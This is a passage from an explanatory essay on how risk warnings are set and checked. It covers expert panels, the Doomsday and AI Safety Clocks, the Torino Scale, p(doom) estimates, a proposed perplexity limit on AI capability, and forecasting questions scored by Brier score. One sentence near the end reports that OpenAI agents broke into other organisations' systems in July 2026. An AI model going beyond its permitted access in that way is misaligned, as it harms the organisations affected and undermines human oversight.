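Even if experts talk until they agree, another group might not reach the same result. Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Conducting Online Expert Panels* by running four panels in parallel. They randomly divided 119 health care specialists among the panels, keeping a balance of researchers and practitioners. Each panel had to decide which of eleven features belonged in the definition of "continuous quality improvement", an approach to improving medical care. The panellists rated the features for a week, discussed the results anonymously for another week, and then rated the features again.

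Discussion reduced disagreement within the panels in 36 of the 43 judgements the researchers compared. But the four panels gave the same verdict on only five of the eleven features. One panel's final definition included eight features and another's included six. Agreement between the panels was 0.36 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The experiment is comparable to the clock in one respect, because experts can't look up the right definition or the right number of seconds.

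Studies of scientific reviewing have found the same pattern. According to *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, earlier research showed that discussion increases agreement within a group of reviewers, but doesn't increase agreement between two groups that discuss the same work separately, and often reduces it. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examined a large European grant programme and found that reviewers, usually three per proposal, agreed closely both before and after they met. The high quality of the proposals may partly explain this.

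Ball asked whether the clock had ever been peer reviewed. Peer review might not settle much, because reviewers often disagree too. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, an analysis of 134,000 reviews for four research funders, measured how consistent an application's average score would be if different reviewers had judged it. The results ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 conventionally considered good. To reach 0.75, the funders would need 8 to 15 independent reviewers per application.

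The Science and Security Board had eighteen members in April 2024, which was enough by this standard. But the calculation assumes independent judgements, and the board's members discuss the setting until they reach a joint one. A panel also needs more members, or more consistent ones, to detect a smaller difference. Grant applications differ a good deal in quality, but the world in January 2026 may have been only slightly more dangerous than a year earlier.

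No second panel seems to have set the Doomsday Clock from the same evidence. The nearest thing to a test came when the captain of Vaidyanathan's student team jokingly suggested four minutes to midnight. She was not an expert, but the Bulletin has published nothing that would show her setting was wrong.

### Private estimates first

The Bulletin relies heavily on the standing of its experts. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether standing predicts accuracy. In six workshops, 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health rated how well they and their colleagues would answer factual questions in their own field. They largely agreed about who the best experts were, even when they had only just met. But the ratings were not significantly related to the accuracy of the experts' answers. The group's average answer after discussion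 was about as accurate as that of its most highly regarded member, and often more accurate.

Other methods get more information from the same people. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each participant privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence. They then see one another's answers, discuss the differences and privately give a second estimate. The organisers average these second estimates. Participants don't have to agree, and the spread of their final estimates shows how uncertain the group is.

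Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried this with 76 people, who predicted 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish and sea temperature. Of the 44 participants who changed their best guesses after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. Six of the eight groups ended up more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' ranges were supposed to contain the true value 80 percent of the time, and the share that did rose from 69 percent to 77 percent.

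Some of the largest improvements came when participants discovered that they had interpreted a question differently from one another. Members of a clock's board could easily have different ideas of what a second means, and they may never notice if they discuss the setting before each writes down their own.

Analysts have used structured methods for decades to assess the safety of nuclear plants and the danger from volcanoes. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper about rising seas, calls the alternative BOGSAT, short for "bunch of guys (or gals) sitting around a table." It rejects the excuse that some dangers are too uncertain for structured methods. The Science and Security Board may already collect private estimates before it meets, but outsiders can't tell because of its secrecy policy.

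Researchers know that structured methods work because they could check the estimates against later outcomes, such as starfish counts. Estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to check this way. The best substitute so far is to test people on easier questions and see whether the more accurate ones agree about the big risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* did this with 169 participants, including experts in particular threats and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of general prediction. By the time of the report, the answers to 38 short-term questions were known.

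Combining the participants' forecasts made them much more accurate, as in the reef study. But accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to what people believed about catastrophe by 2100, so the results don't show whether the optimists or the pessimists deserve more trust. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Someone who calls every warning exaggerated can build up a good record in the same way until a catastrophe occurs.

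In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much. If a clock's keeper had put both groups on one board, the clock's setting would have depended on how many members came from each.

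### What better procedure could fix

The Bulletin could correct three faults in how it runs its clock without knowing anything more about the future. These are its secrecy, its undefined units and its use of a single total for unlike threats. Each board member could privately estimate the yearly chance of a nuclear war, an AI catastrophe and every other disaster on the list, once before the board's discussion and once after it, and the Bulletin could publish all the estimates. Vaughan could then see how the board had reached its result, and Lemonick would no longer have to guess what a minute meant. A government could see the nuclear risk fall while the AI risk rose. IMD could do the same, and could also publish the missing rule for turning its evidence into minutes.

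Ball's question would be harder to settle. If the board's average for nuclear war was 1 percent a year and a rival panel's was 0.1 percent, both could be right about everything they could check and still disagree for centuries. That difficulty affects any judgement about a rare catastrophe, including the judgement that the Bulletin is scaremongering. A published probability could at least be tested to some extent, whereas a setting of 85 seconds to midnight would be no easier to refute even after three hundred years of peace. If a panel put the yearly chance of nuclear war at 10 percent, thirty years of peace would make it look badly mistaken, because its estimate implies only a 4 percent chance of such a long peace.

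## What would a more checkable warning look like?

Astronomers also warn the public with a single number, but theirs follows from a published rule. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the Torino Scale to show how much danger a newly discovered asteroid or comet poses. Its levels run from 0 to 10 and depend on the probability that the object will hit the Earth and the energy of the impact. The paper that introduced the scale, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, recommends always giving the level with the date of the close approach.

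Level 0 means that a collision is practically impossible or the object is too small to do much damage. Level 1 is for routine discoveries, which give "no cause for public attention or public concern" according to the official definitions in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*. An object with at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth reaches Level 3 if it could destroy a local area and Level 4 if it could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain.

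### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), it was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to cause severe local damage, and would pass close to the Earth on 22 December 2032. Once the chance of a collision passed 1 percent, its size put it at Level 3 on the Torino Scale.

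BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* lists NASA's published figures. The chance of impact rose from 1.2 percent to 2.3, then 2.6, and peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5 percent the next day and to 0.28 percent the day after. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* reports that the asteroid dropped to Level 1 as soon as the chance was below 1 percent. It was at Level 0 within days.

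The rise before the fall follows from the geometry and is not a mistake. Suppose the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide and covers about 1.3 percent of that line, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3 percent if all points are equally likely. Better observations shorten the line. If they cut it to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. The next cut will probably leave the Earth off the line, and the chance then drops to almost nothing.

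Binzel told Live Science that astronomers expect a Level 3 asteroid to end up with no chance of impact. The warning therefore included a forecast, which came true. NASA and the European Space Agency also got similar results from the same observations, with their estimates of the chance of impact peaking at 3.1 percent and 2.8 percent, respectively.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, notifies governments when the chance of an impact reaches 1 percent, and must also issue a new notice if the chance later falls below that. In its last notice on 2024 YR4, IAWN (2025) put the chance at 0.004 percent, or one in 26,000.

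The Torino Scale works because gravity is predictable and telescopes can keep measuring an asteroid's path. The Science and Security Board has no comparable way to measure how likely a nuclear war is. But a clock's keeper could still set a rule in advance, attach a date to a warning, or say what would end it.

Poorly worded warnings can frighten people even when the rule behind them is good. In 2005, astronomers revised the scale's descriptions to make them easier to understand and, as Rayl (2005) reported, to calm fears of doomsday collisions. They could do this without changing the calculation because the scale keeps the number separate from its description.

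### The colours of homeland security

The United States once had a terrorism scale that resembled the Torino scale but had no rule for setting the level. The Homeland Security Advisory System began in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks, and had five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe risk. Officials chose the colour by judging intelligence that the public could not see. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Red was used only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

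In 2009 a task force appointed by Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, found that the public had lost confidence in the colour-coded alert system. When she announced its end in January 2011, she said the colours had often given people little practical information. A traveller who heard that the level was orange didn't know what the threat was, where it was or what to do about it.

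The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, issues alerts about particular threats. Each alert describes the threat, as far as secrecy allows, and the steps people can take. It expires on a set date unless officials extend it.

Both risk clocks have the faults that ended the colour-coded warnings. The Doomsday Clock has stayed near midnight for years, and people can't tell from either clock's number what to do. IMD could easily add an expiry date to the AI Safety Clock's settings. If its 18-minute setting had been valid for six months, IMD would have had to renew or change it in September 2026, and the public would know that somebody had re-examined the evidence.

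### Ten percent in ten years

The main alternative to the clocks as a warning about AI is a stated probability of catastrophe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade set off a public argument about such numbers. He gave the estimate after a colleague resigned from Anthropic over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

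Individual estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists figures from "above zero" for Sam Altman to more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), adds two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together. In late November, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reported a warning by Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher.

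Surveys of larger groups give much lower figures. The best-known one, in 2023, had 2,778 AI researchers as participants. One version of its main question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey was run again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon".

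The most recent expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose 339 experts from industry, universities and policy make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The organisers want forecasts that later events can prove wrong. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they asked the panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

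The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's medians with those of four AI models, which answered a similar question in September. The table shows both alongside the older surveys.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
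| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |

The medians don't show how widely the estimates varied. In the 2022 tournament, answers in nearly every group ranged from zero to about 75 percent, according to Shendruk. Even the four AI models' estimates for 2050 differed by a factor of five, from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

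The choice of respondents matters just as much. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, changes in the wording, and more than two years of progress in AI.

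The panel's answers also depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians for a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median for 2050 was 1 percent in the slow scenario and 5 percent in the rapid one.

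In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. If the panel is making the same mistake, then by its own reasoning its overall figure of 2 percent by 2050 is too low and should be closer to 5 percent.

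### A hunch with a percent sign

Many commentators in September 2026 thought that nobody should use such figures at all. Shendruk called p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured anything. She wrote that combining experts' guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, accepts a percentage as a statement of personal confidence but warns that it creates "an illusion of precision".

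Others doubted the motives or the track record of people who predict doom. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, said in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that such arguments "just don’t really hold water" and help the companies recruit. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compared the 10 percent figure with old predictions that now look foolish, such as political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 prediction that the world was moving inescapably towards nuclear war.

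In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) worries about what the numbers are for. He recalls a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider that the demand might be for laptops and game consoles, so its forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless. Similarly, a government could not learn from a correct p(doom) whether to worry most about pathogens, cyberattacks or weapons. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part in one of Grace's surveys. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

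These are good reasons not to treat a probability as a measurement, but they apply at least as strongly to a clock. A setting of 18 minutes to midnight is also a hunch, and it doesn't state a probability. In her own article, Shendruk changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", and anyone can correct the error because his statement included a period. IMD's setting doesn't include one, so readers couldn't catch a similar error about it.

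Probabilities can also show that two people really disagree. Hubinger put the chance that all humans would die within ten years at more than 10 percent. The panel's median was 2 percent for the death of a tenth of humanity over a longer period. Anything that fulfilled Hubinger's prediction would also fulfil the panel's, so if they agreed about AI, the panel's figure should be higher than his. It is less than a fifth of his, and the different wording of the two predictions can't explain that gap.

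Time will at least partly settle a few of these disagreements. If Jurkovic's 50 percent refers to a catastrophe of the size the panel considered, it implies an even chance of reaching 2031 without one, while the panel's 0.3 percent implies near certainty. A reader who finds both forecasts equally believable now should favour the panel's by about two to one if no such catastrophe has happened by then.

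Harford saw some promise in forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe and learn from. The panel also made a forecast of this kind. Its experts gave a median probability of 62 percent that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent, and the general public gave 35 percent. They thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes, and knowing this is more useful to a government than a single figure for the risk of catastrophe.

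The AI models' forecasts are cheap to produce. Their dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), runs every week and includes each model's short rationale and main sources. There is some reason to trust the forecasts, because AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if some condition held. All four models in the first version came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose products are part of the risk the models were estimating.

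### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI has proposed a number that measures what AI can do instead of how likely it is to cause a disaster. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

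Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability for each possible next word, and perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If those probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, which is the typical (geometric mean) probability, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

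Two laboratories with the same model and the same text will get the same perplexity, so the result can be checked independently, unlike the setting of either clock. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by publishing his company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

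That last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more capable agents while their perplexity stayed the same. The limit could even encourage growing autonomy, which IMD counts as a danger.

Danger depends on safeguards and on what people let AI do, as well as on capability, so even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to measure it. A single agreed number may still be useful for starting a safety review, just as a 1 percent chance of an asteroid impact starts a notification. But companies, unlike asteroids, will change their behaviour to stay below a limit.

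### Repairs that keep the clock face

The keepers could make their clocks more checkable without giving up the symbol, for example by giving each threat its own setting. Wellerstein came close to proposing this when he suggested that climate change may need its own symbol, and IMD has in effect done it for AI. The expert panel shows that people can divide the risk this way. Its organisers compared each expert's figure for AI with their figure for all causes. The median share for AI was about 67 percent of the catastrophic risk this century if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

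A separate setting for each threat would make the Doomsday Clock much more complicated. Four clocks wouldn't fit in a headline, and journalists would probably report the one closest to midnight. The Bulletin could do the same officially, with one large clock for the worst threat and small ones below it for the others. But the large clock would then stay still when the lesser threats got worse.

The keeper of a clock could also publish its members' estimates anonymously. Structured methods for expert groups, such as the IDEA protocol, recommend private estimates, though nobody seems to have made a formal proposal to the Bulletin or IMD. The median could still set the hands, so readers who want only the headline would still get it. But the keeper's message would sound less certain if the estimates ranged from 40 seconds to five minutes. On a board of about eighteen, outsiders might also guess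 who gave which estimate, particularly if one member is known for strong opinions.

A keeper could also state in advance what would move the hands and how far. The Bulletin, IMD and INHUMAIN.AI have all named developments that could move their clocks, but none has said by how much, and most of the developments IMD named would move its clock closer to midnight.

Triggers should work in both directions because today's risk estimate should equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. A board member might put the yearly risk at 3 percent if a certain signal appears by a deadline and at 1 percent if it doesn't, and give the signal a 40 percent chance of appearing. The member's estimate today should be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.8 percent. It would rise if the signal appeared and fall if the deadline passed without it. If a keeper would move the hand forward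 for the signal but never back for its absence, the clock is either too far from midnight today or will be too close to it later if the signal doesn't appear.

Choosing the signals is a research problem. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and identified 75 questions whose answers would most change their estimates of AI risk. Their method wasn't designed for clocks, but it would suit one. A clock's keeper could also tie its triggers to the level of risk it would accept. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, 61 percent of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

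Triggers make a clock less flexible, since nobody can list every important event beforehand. The clock's keeper could reserve the right to depart from them if it explains why. But triggers might be simpler for the public than the present system, because "we will move the clock back a minute if this treaty takes effect" is easier to understand than a list of thirty developments.

### One question for 2027

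IMD's clearest signal was autonomous agents "operating continuously across organizations with minimal human oversight". People could argue for years about whether that has happened, because IMD didn't define "continuously" or "minimal". The following question, an invented example, replaces those words with numbers:

*Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI system work for 30 days in a row inside the computer systems of at least three independent organisations, with a person approving fewer than one in a hundred of the actions by which it spends money, changes records or contacts outsiders?*

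The question also needs a resolution rule, which says how to decide the answer. The answer is yes if, by 31 March 2028, two of the organisations have publicly confirmed the facts or an outside auditor has published them from the system's logs. Otherwise it is no. Three judges, whom IMD names beforehand, decide unclear cases by majority vote.

A strict rule will sometimes exclude an event that seems to belong. The OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026 would not have counted unless they had kept going for a month. The expert panel forecast whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count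 because the models had already been released.

The wording of a forecasting question also has to match how people later report the result. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an early result from the panel. It had first presented the result as an ordinary probability, but the forecasters had predicted how other people would answer.

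Suppose one of IMD's experts gives the question a 70 percent chance of a yes and another gives it 20 percent. Their forecasts can be compared using the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. If the answer is yes, the 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

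| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Squaring the error gives experts a reason to report what they believe. An expert who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting it (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Exaggerating to 100 percent would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and retreating to 50 percent would worsen it to 0.25.

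IMD would need dozens of questions before it could tell from the scores whose judgement to trust. The scores would also be nearly useless for forecasts of the catastrophe itself, because if nothing happens, forecasts of 0.1 percent and 1 percent get scores that differ by less than 0.0001. A yes to the question about agents would not necessarily mean more danger, since a routine program that settles invoices among three companies could meet every condition. The experts would still have to judge how much the answer matters, and IMD would have to publish that judgement before the answer was known.

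A clock's keeper could use the same questions in a yearly review of its past reasons, saying which were right, which were wrong and which are still open. People who forecast AI progress already do this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked predictions on topics including company revenue, cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI. Nobody seems to have proposed a regular review for a risk clock, but one might have revealed that IMD counted the end of President Biden's executive order in three separate announcements.

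A review could go on a separate page that most people would never open, so it would not complicate the clock. It would hurt the keeper's reputation, because journalists who now write about the new setting each January could write about last year's mistakes instead.
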